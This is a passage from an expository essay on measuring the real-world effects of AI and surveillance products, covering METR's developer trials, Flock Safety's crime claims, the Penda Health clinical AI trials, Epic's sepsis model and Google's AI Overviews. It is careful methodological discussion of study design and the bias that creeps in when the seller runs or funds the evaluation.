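The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 Copilot licences in the same period, published its own evaluation in August 2025. It asked users how much time they saved and also compared people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, though the time saved on emails was very small. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data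 in Excel. The department found no evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive.

This doesn't disprove the 26-minute figure. Productivity was not a main aim of the department's evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so it could easily have missed a gain. But the set tasks show why a time saving is hard to interpret without a measure of quality. For example, saving seven minutes on slides helps little if a colleague then spends ten minutes fixing them.

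People may also answer a different question from the one that matters to their employer. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer their current tasks would have taken without AI, and how much more valuable AI had made their work to them, their team or their managers. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap could arise because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up most, even when those tasks aren't very important.

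The survey's value figures also warrant caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that these employees had in mind its earlier finding that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

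### METR's randomised trials

That finding came from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software (software whose code is public). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because each developer had tasks in both groups, differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

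In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. Yet when METR asked the developers afterwards, they believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points. They were wrong about the direction of the effect even though they were experts describing work they had just done. They may have spent less effort on each task and mistaken this for less time, or remembered the impressive successes better than the waiting and correcting.

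METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The table gives METR's reported change in task time when AI was allowed, so a negative figure means that AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
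| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the later trial include zero, so neither result on its own is clear evidence that AI saved time. Still, a rough calculation from the intervals, treating the two trials as independent, suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the change from 19% slower to 18% faster. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16.

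METR thinks the later figures are too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and those who expected the most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

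If developers hold back the few tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight would each take five hours without AI, and AI saves 5% on each. The other two would each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of almost half. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds a saving of 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer holds back the tasks before any are assigned.

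After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Other developers found it hard to record their time when they did something else while the AI worked. The quality of the work may also have differed between the two groups of tasks, because some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one than in the other.

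METR's argument about the direction of the error is convincing, but nobody knows how large the error is. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger who writes as TFD looked for larger effects within the published data. The saving was 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to speed up substantially, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated saving. So the effect seems to be larger where people expect it to be, which supports METR's view. But the data can't show how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody submitted. Some of that help might not be a real saving, since a developer might never have spent 20 hours on such a task without AI.

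### When people won't work without AI

The refusals in METR's trial are an example of non-compliance, in which people don't follow their random assignment. Employees assigned to use AI may ignore it, and those assigned to work without it may use a private account. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or have more suitable work, so comparing actual users with actual non-users doesn't solve the problem.

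One repair is to randomise an offer of access, and not require anyone to accept it or to stop using AI they already have. Researchers first compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the AI. They then divide by the difference in use:

effect of use = (average result with offer − average result without offer) / (share using AI with offer − share using AI without offer)

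Suppose an insurer offers an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its claims staff. Of the staff offered it, 80% use AI, while 30% of the others use AI tools they found themselves. Staff with the offer settle an average of 42 claims a week, and the others settle 40, so the offer added two claims a week per person. But it raised the share of staff using AI by only 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of using AI is 2/0.5, or four claims a week.

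The calculation works because the lottery makes the two groups alike. In both, the offer makes no difference to the roughly 30% who would use AI anyway or the 20% who would never use it. The whole gain must come from the other 50%, so the estimate of four claims applies only to them. The keenest users may benefit more.

The estimate also depends on the offer affecting results only through the use of AI. If the licence comes with a day of training on how to organise claims, the training may have produced part of the gain. The estimate also depends on the offer not leading anyone to use AI less.

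Dividing by 0.5 doubles both the effect and the margin of error, so the insurer needs about four times as many staff as it would if everyone complied. If 70% of staff without the offer already used AI, the difference in use would be only 0.1, and the insurer would need about 100 times as many. Randomised offers are therefore most useful early, before most people have started using AI on their own.

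A trial can also randomly assign people or teams, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI. Participants are then not tempted to hold back the tasks that AI does best, because the same rule covers all their work. METR warns that randomising people would lead to more refusals, since some would have to do all their work without AI, and would make an effect harder to detect.

Assigning AI access by team has a further advantage when one person's output adds to a colleague's work. If a developer with AI writes twice as much code and a colleague without AI has to review it, the colleague gets slower. Comparing the two would make that delay look like a benefit of AI. If everyone on a team has the same access, most of the delay appears in the team's own results. However, a company may have only a dozen teams, too few to average out an unusual one.

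METR also proposed shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. It has since used a fixed task to compare two AI models. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

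Nobody had to give up AI or choose which tasks to submit, so this design avoids the main problems of the earlier trial. But it measures the gain from switching from an older model to a newer one, not the gain from using AI at all. It also tested only one task, with a result that was easy to measure, and work with a vaguer goal could benefit more or less.

### Counting the finished work

Researchers can count what people produce instead of guessing how much time AI saves them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) counted the pull requests of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A change in staff doesn't explain this, because the average among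 the 246 developers active in both periods rose from 22.9 to 49.3. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

It is harder to say how much of the doubling came from AI, because the study has no comparison company and the headline figure only compares output before and after. One of the study's statistical models implies that developers within the company submitted about 27% more pull requests once they adopted AI, but most of the estimated gain was linked to how much they had used it since. He and colleagues treat that link as an association, not proof of cause, because a developer with a lot to do may both use AI more and submit more work. They also tried methods that adjust for company-wide changes over time, but these attribute the surge in early 2026 to such changes instead of to AI. If everyone was getting better at using AI in the same months, these methods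 understate its effect.

The number of pull requests is also a measure of activity, and the company had made it a target. Developers who know their employer is counting can split one large change into several small ones. A doubling of pull requests is therefore weaker evidence that useful work doubled than it would have been without the target.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculates that AI coding tools more than doubled what a researcher can get done. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, since an AI that writes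 200 lines where a person would write 100 doubles the line count without getting more done.

More output can also create more work for the people who check it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI tools. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents wrote. A study that counts the agents' output but not the time spent reading it has the same gap as the estimate based on chat transcripts. If employees don't read the output, it may lead to mistakes later.

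In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best evidence on how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't, and compared how the two groups' activity changed before and after adoption. This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool (the parallel trends assumption). If developers adopted AI because they were starting ambitious new projects, the assumption would fail and the tool would look more productive than it was.

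They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types. The cumulative rise reached 140% when developers also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, AI users started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are versions of a program ready for people to use. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, each release involved more than twice as many commits as before.

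Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work, such as testing and deciding what to build, that AI had not sped up as much. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. Anthropic's calculation uses a slightly different elasticity, between the tasks within an occupation. But 0.25 is well below both the 1 that Anthropic first assumed and the 0.5 that roughly halved its estimate, and it comes from data on what developers finished.

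A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain for most industries. It is less clear whether users benefited. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. Total use can miss benefits, because people have limited time for their phones, and a better app may replace a worse one or let them finish sooner.

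## When the company being judged runs or supplies the study

Anthropic estimated the time saved by AI that it sells, and two founders of a predictive policing company helped run the Los Angeles trial of their algorithm. Both are developer-commissioned studies, meaning that the company whose product is being evaluated paid for the study, ran it or supplied its data. Such a study can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because the company often makes the choices that determine which numbers appear.

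### Choices that shape a result

Flock Safety, which sells the plate readers in the car-theft study of 216 agencies, has promoted its cameras for years with stories about individual towns. Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) checked four of the places Flock cited most often. Flock claimed a 70% drop in crime in San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County, but the police chief told Forbes that the figure wasn't accurate. Home burglaries there fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, but the town had 60 in 2019, the year before the cameras arrived, and 63 in 2023.

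Flock credited its cameras with a 43% fall in crime in a neighbourhood of Dayton, Ohio, between 2018 and 2020, but the cameras only arrived in March 2020. Crime fell 28% from 2019 to 2020. A Flock spokesperson replied that the case studies were meant to show how different communities use the technology.

The company chose the towns as well as the periods. It can also choose among outcomes. Suppose it tests a useless system at five sites and measures four outcomes at each. If the 20 results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant improvement by luck. The company can also choose the statistical model. In the Buffalo roadblock study, changing the model turned an estimated fall in violent crime into an estimated rise.

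A company can also improve its product during a study and count only the results after the improvement. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but those results then apply to the final version, often used with the company's staff available to help.

Last, the company chooses whether to publish. Suppose a product cuts crime by 5%, and each study of it has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 percentage points. About one study in six would find a significant reduction, and the average reduction in those studies would be about 12.5%. If the company published only those, the average published effect would be two and a half times the real one.

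### How much larger the effects are

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) measured the combined result of such choices in education research, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of research on school programmes. The average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in developer-commissioned studies and less than 0.2 in independent ones. An effect of 0.3 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, and an effect of 0.2 to the 58th.

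The clearinghouse screens studies for quality, so obviously bad research by developers doesn't fully explain the gap. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports that Wolf and colleagues also found evidence that the developers' programmes were not simply better. According to Kappan, an education magazine, Wolf's possible explanations are that developers leave unfavourable results unpublished, exclude pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests.

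Criminologists found an even larger gap. *The impact of program developers as evaluators on criminal recidivism* (Petrosino and Soydan, 2005) examined 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people reoffending. The average effect was about 0.47 standard deviations when the evaluators had developed the programme or strongly influenced how it ran, and close to zero when they were outsiders. If half of an untreated group reoffended, an effect of 0.47 would mean about 30% of the treated group did.

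In *No effects in independent prevention trials* (2009), the Cambridge criminologist Manuel Eisner compared trials of four prevention programmes, including one against bullying and one for parents, and found much smaller effects when independent researchers ran the evaluation. He set out two explanations for the difference. In the "cynical view", developers have a stake in the result and make choices that inflate it, even unintentionally. In the "high fidelity view", developers deliver the programme better, because they train the staff properly and notice when someone skips a session.

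Other criminologists replied that this pattern can't show which view is right. Developers may pick sites where they expect competent local staff, which would produce larger effects even if the analysis were unbiased. Independent evaluators may also be biased, perhaps towards finding that nothing works.

Researchers can partly separate the explanations by recording how well each site delivered the programme. In a later study, Wolf found larger effects on tests written by people with a possible stake in the programme than on tests written by others. Differences in delivery, study quality or the pupils did not explain the gap. This supports the cynical view, at least for the choice of outcome measure.

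Even on the high-fidelity view, a buyer has reason to lower the estimate, because a town that buys cameras or a clinic that buys an AI assistant may not get the attention the developer gave its test sites.

### One crime in ten

In February 2024, Flock Safety claimed in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* that its technology was used to solve more than 700,000 crimes a year.

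The figure came from a survey that Flock Safety ran between April and June 2023. The company asked its police customers about the crimes they had solved, and kept 123 responses that were detailed enough to analyse. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that the survey asked how many arrests an agency could directly attribute to a Flock camera, and requested the case records. Flock's staff looked for factors that were associated with more solved crimes, such as the number of cameras, and used the results to estimate a total for all of the company's customers. They then divided that total by the number of crimes reported in the United States.

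Each step could inflate the figure. Agencies that record their successes with the cameras were probably more likely to give usable answers. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas, told Forbes that extrapolating from Flock's customers was like predicting an election by polling your friends. As with the Croydon arrests, the figure also doesn't show how many of those cases the police would have solved anyway.

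Flock also estimated how the share of crimes solved, or clearance rate, varied with the number of cameras. *Study validates impact of Flock Safety's LPR technology on crime clearance rates*, an article on the police news site Police1, reports that one more camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. A department with 100 officers would need another 100 cameras, and Lexington, Kentucky, pays $236,000 a year for that many. If the 9.1% is a relative increase, a department that solved 20% of its crimes would then solve 21.8%. But this is only a correlation, and departments that can afford more cameras may also have more detectives.

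Flock's press release, as carried by the trade site SecurityInformed, described two academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler, as independent experts who had overseen and validated the research. But IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, notes that the paper lists only two authors, both Flock employees, and thanks the academics for their "consultation".

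A month after the release, Nhan told 404 Media in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, "I personally would have done things much differently." He thought police departments' data was too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis, and was planning to interview agencies instead. In excerpts quoted in Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock's ALPRs Reduce Crime*, Nhan also said that the two academics had joined late in the process. Emails obtained by 404 Media showed Flock recommending police departments for their next paper. In one, Nhan told a department that he hoped to see a "big swing" in its data after the cameras arrived. A study by an outside researcher can therefore have the same bias in site selection as one by the company.

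Flock used the method despite Nhan's doubts. In October 2025, the company presented slides to Houston's city council in which it raised the share to 15% (Flock Safety's *Shape a safer future, together* (2025)). In a footnote, it credited the method to "the TCU study" (TCU is Nhan's university) and said the data were confidential.

The company's next survey, Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), was larger and better documented. Nearly 700 agencies responded, and Flock invited outside researchers to criticise the method. Flock estimated that its technology had helped with 20% of solved cases in the areas it serves. It weighted the answers by each agency's actual number of solved cases, so small towns didn't count as much as large cities. But the agencies had estimated their percentages rather than measured them, and weighting doesn't correct errors in those estimates.

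The new survey also makes the old claim look too high. Flock puts its customers' share of national crime at a little over 40%. If they solve crimes at about the same rate as other agencies, 20% of their solved cases is about 8% of solved cases nationally. Most reported crimes go unsolved, as Flock notes, so those cases are at most about 4% of reported crimes. The old claim, from 2024, was 10%, when Flock had fewer customers.

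Yet in July 2026, a Flock spokesman said the technology helped solve "20 to 25 percent of all reported crime in America", or 800,000 to a million crimes a year (Solman, 2026, *Police cameras help solve crimes, but spark privacy debate*). These figures imply that Americans report about 4 million crimes a year, while the 2024 claim implied 7 million. The spokesman may have confused the share of solved cases in customers' areas with the share of all reported crimes.

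The cameras may still be useful. Detectives in many places value them, and the 2026 study of car thefts, in which outsiders analysed FBI data, is much better evidence that they have an effect. But that study doesn't support the claim that they help solve a tenth of all crime either.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

A company can take part in a much stronger study than Flock's survey. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses an assistant called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can ignore the advice.

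*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

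| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, March–April | 95% interval | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% | 17% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1–19% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 6% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 4% |

The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it unlikely that the clinicians with the tool were better to begin with.

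Still, OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked there and ten worked for Penda. Their choices affect what the main results mean. The main analysis leaves out the first month, when Penda was still adjusting the alerts and fixing delays that made the advice arrive too late. Clinicians with the tool were also ignoring many of its red alerts, and from March Penda coached them individually and showed them how their response to the alerts compared with their colleagues'.

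The main result therefore reflects the combined effect of an improved tool and a campaign to get people to use it. Weighting the two periods by their number of visits would give reductions of roughly 12% in diagnostic errors and 9% in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues present the larger effect after February as evidence that the coaching worked. That is plausible, but for treatment errors the difference between the periods is just within the range of chance. Korom and colleagues were open about the first month, so readers can recalculate the main result, which Flock's customers could not do for the 10% figure.

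A bigger limitation is that the doctors judged written notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details will produce fuller notes even if the patient gets the same care. The study also used OpenAI's own models as raters, and their ratings showed a larger benefit. Treatment errors were 22% lower in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% lower in the doctors' ratings.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Korom and colleagues treated this result as exploratory.

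Preparations for a separate trial had already begun by then. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the trial that March, before anyone had published results from the first study. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days, losing contact with about 1%. Six Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which patients' clinicians had the tool, decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or a missed diagnosis.

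Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval running from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range was 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

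The second trial also found better notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans, so OpenAI's involvement doesn't seem to explain these improvements. But neither study showed that patients recovered more often, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* makes both points.

The trial was not fully independent either. Three of its authors worked for Penda, and the clinics' own software switched the tool on and off. The important difference is that people outside Penda and OpenAI collected and judged the main outcome, and had chosen what to measure before anyone knew the results.

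### Safer replies and safer people

Even good evidence about a clinician's notes is only indirect evidence about patients. Evidence about a chatbot's conversations is more indirect, because the company usually doesn't know what happens to users afterward.

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to define good replies to people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the share of replies that fell short of these standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic.

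The company reported that clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met the standard, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The two results use different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show whether the automated grader was more generous than the clinicians.

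These graders can show whether replies changed in the way OpenAI wanted. That is useful because a reply that encourages a delusion is bad whatever happens next. A second team of clinicians could check the grading if OpenAI gave them the conversations and the standards. They would disagree with some of the grades, because the experts in the study agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

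No grader can tell from a reply whether it made the reader safer. Someone who gets a crisis-line number may call it, ignore it, or close the app and look for a chatbot that will keep talking. If fewer users mention suicide the following week, that could be because they feel better or because they have learned not to mention it. To measure the effect on people, researchers would need to use interviews or medical records to compare what happened to similar users of the old and new versions, and OpenAI's figures don't include such a comparison.

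OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. Because this behaviour is so rare, a small detection error can greatly affect the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to the count. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers substantially.

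### What Meta's permission bought

Outside researchers can study the effects of a chatbot or a social network much better if the company lets them change it for some users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this for the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a group of 17 academics who worked with Meta's own researchers. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics. The academics preregistered their plans, and their leaders had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta could object to a paper only on privacy or legal grounds.

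Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), which gave them access that no outsider could otherwise have had. They randomly gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the one ranked by Meta's algorithm. Over three months, these users spent less time on Meta's platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

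The academics gave Meta's staff control of the raw data and had to rely on them to know what the company could measure. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe its work, concluded that the research was rigorous, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and didn't recommend it as a model for future collaborations.

Meta also kept control of the product. Around the election, it introduced dozens of emergency measures against misinformation, some of which changed how the algorithm ranked posts. In a 2024 response in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures overlapped with the experiment, and found that the share of untrustworthy news in what users saw fell by at least 24% during that period. So the experiment partly tested a temporary version of the algorithm, but a reader of the original paper might conclude that Meta's usual algorithm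 protects people from misinformation.

Guess and colleagues defended their study, and had cautioned in the paper that the results might not apply to other periods. Meta had also announced some of the measures publicly at the time. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for those months. But the ranking changes mostly affected people with the algorithmic feed, so the experiment can't show how the newest-first feed would have compared with the algorithm in an ordinary month. Only Meta could have kept the algorithm constant, and it had good reasons not to during a tense election.

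### Degrees of independence

"Independent" can describe anything from a professor who commented on a draft to a team that collected its own data, so asking what the company still controlled is more informative. The table lists arrangements from least to most independent.

| Who does what | What the company still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company does the study, perhaps with outside advisers | Data, outcomes, analysis and publication | Flock Safety's 10% of crime; OpenAI's figures on replies |
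| The company helps to analyse the results, but outsiders rate them without knowing who had the product | Choice of outcomes and raters, analysis and publication | Korom and colleagues in Nairobi |
| Outsiders control the analysis and publication, but the company runs the experiment | Raw data and changes to the product | Meta's election studies |
| Outsiders combine the company's treatment or exposure record with outcomes from elsewhere | Activation dates or mileage | The 2026 plate-reader study; the insurance institute's analysis of Waymo |
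| Outsiders assign the product and collect the outcomes | The product itself and access to its users | Agweyu and colleagues in Nairobi |

Some studies don't fit into just one row. In the second Nairobi trial, for example, Penda was both the deployer and a partner, and its staff helped write the paper. The right to publish is especially important, because a company that can block unfavourable papers can make even a series of well-run studies misleading.

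The scale also doesn't rank studies by the quality of their design. Korom and colleagues had a direct interest in AI Consult, but they used random assignment and blinded raters. The UChicago Justice Project had no stake in ShotSpotter's sales, yet its headline comparison of police response times was between winter and summer.

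## Evidence the deployer does not control

The election studies needed Meta's cooperation, which it could have refused. Other evidence doesn't depend on the deployer's permission. A third party may already record the outcomes, as insurers did for driverless cars and the FBI did for the plate-reader study. Users can record what a product does on their own screens, anyone can recount figures that a company has published, and some public bodies can demand documents. Each of these sources has gaps, and most give an outsider only part of what is needed to estimate an effect.

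### A hospital tests its supplier's warnings

Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Each had records of its patients' risk scores and outcomes, so it could test the warnings itself.

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert threshold that Epic considered suitable, the model flagged 18% of stays but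 missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures were therefore attainable, but a hospital couldn't assume it would match them. One likely problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the warnings gave them no new information.

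In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which it adjusts to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan. This time the outside test largely confirmed Epic's figures. The AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025.

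The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).

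The model can also affect a hospital's records. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, which could make the alert appear correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the new alerts added little error of this kind. The comparison can't rule out an error that both versions share, because the old version had been sending alerts too.

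None of these tests measured whether patients did better. A warning helps only if it arrives before the doctor would have acted and changes the treatment. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of the first version in a Cleveland emergency department. When doctors and a pharmacist received the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. As with crime forecasts, a mediocre predictor can still be useful, at least where a pharmacist follows up the alerts.

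### Police records, hospital records and surveys

The police usually hold the crime records used to measure outcomes, and those records can be unreliable. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police recorded crime in England and Wales. The Office for National Statistics had found that recorded crime fell about twice as fast as crime in the national victim survey between 2006–07 and 2011–12, which suggested that officers were recording a shrinking share of the crimes people reported. After that finding, serving and former officers told a parliamentary committee that forces had downgraded offences or left them out, partly to meet targets.

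Later that year, the police inspectorate compared reports from the public with the crimes that forces had recorded. It estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, including a third of violent offences. It later estimated that forces were recording about 92% of reported crimes, up from about 81%. That change alone would raise recorded crime by about 15%. A force that introduced a new system during those years could have reduced crime by a tenth and still recorded more crimes than before.

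Hospital records avoid this problem for serious violence. In Cardiff, emergency departments asked injured patients where the violence had happened and passed the answers, without names, to the police and the council. In a 2011 *BMJ* paper, Curtis Florence and colleagues compared Cardiff with 14 similar cities, using monthly averages per 100,000 people.

| Record | Cardiff before | Cardiff after | Other cities before | Other cities after |
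|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 | 82 | 54 | 114 |

A before-and-after comparison of the police figures for Cardiff alone would have shown a 52% increase in woundings, while hospital admissions for violence fell. Cardiff did better than the other cities on both measures. Much of the rise in recorded woundings probably came from changes in recording that affected all the cities.

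Hospital data don't cover theft, though, and they miss victims who don't seek treatment. Most hospitals also don't record the street where an assault took place, which an evaluation of cameras on that street would need. Researchers usually need approval from the hospital or a health authority to use the records.

Victim surveys include crimes that nobody reported to the police, but they rarely have enough respondents in one place. A survey of 35,000 people, spread across England and Wales in proportion to population, would include about 230 in a borough the size of Croydon. If 2% of them had been burgled, that would be about five victims, far too few to detect a 10% fall in burglary. Household surveys also miss shoplifting, one of the crimes that town-centre cameras are supposed to prevent. These surveys are better for checking whether police recording has changed nationally than for evaluating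 a local system.

### Clicks measured in the browser

For many online products, no outside organization records outcomes. Google knows how often people click on websites in its search results, while each website's owner sees only that site's visitors. Since 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results, and publishers have complained that readers no longer visit their sites.

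In August 2025, Google's head of search rejected this in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that their average quality had risen, meaning that fewer people quickly returned to the search page. She attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that came before the summaries, but gave no figures for the trend in clicks.

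Two weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had published results from people who let it record their browsing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In March 2025, 900 American adults made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary about 1% of the time.

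These figures don't show how many clicks the summaries prevented, because Google was more likely to show a summary for a long query or a question, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features and for differences between people, and the gap remained, though their model implies it was smaller for long questions. With a summary, the odds of a click were about 44% lower for a plain five-word search and about 24% lower for an eight-word question containing a noun and a verb.

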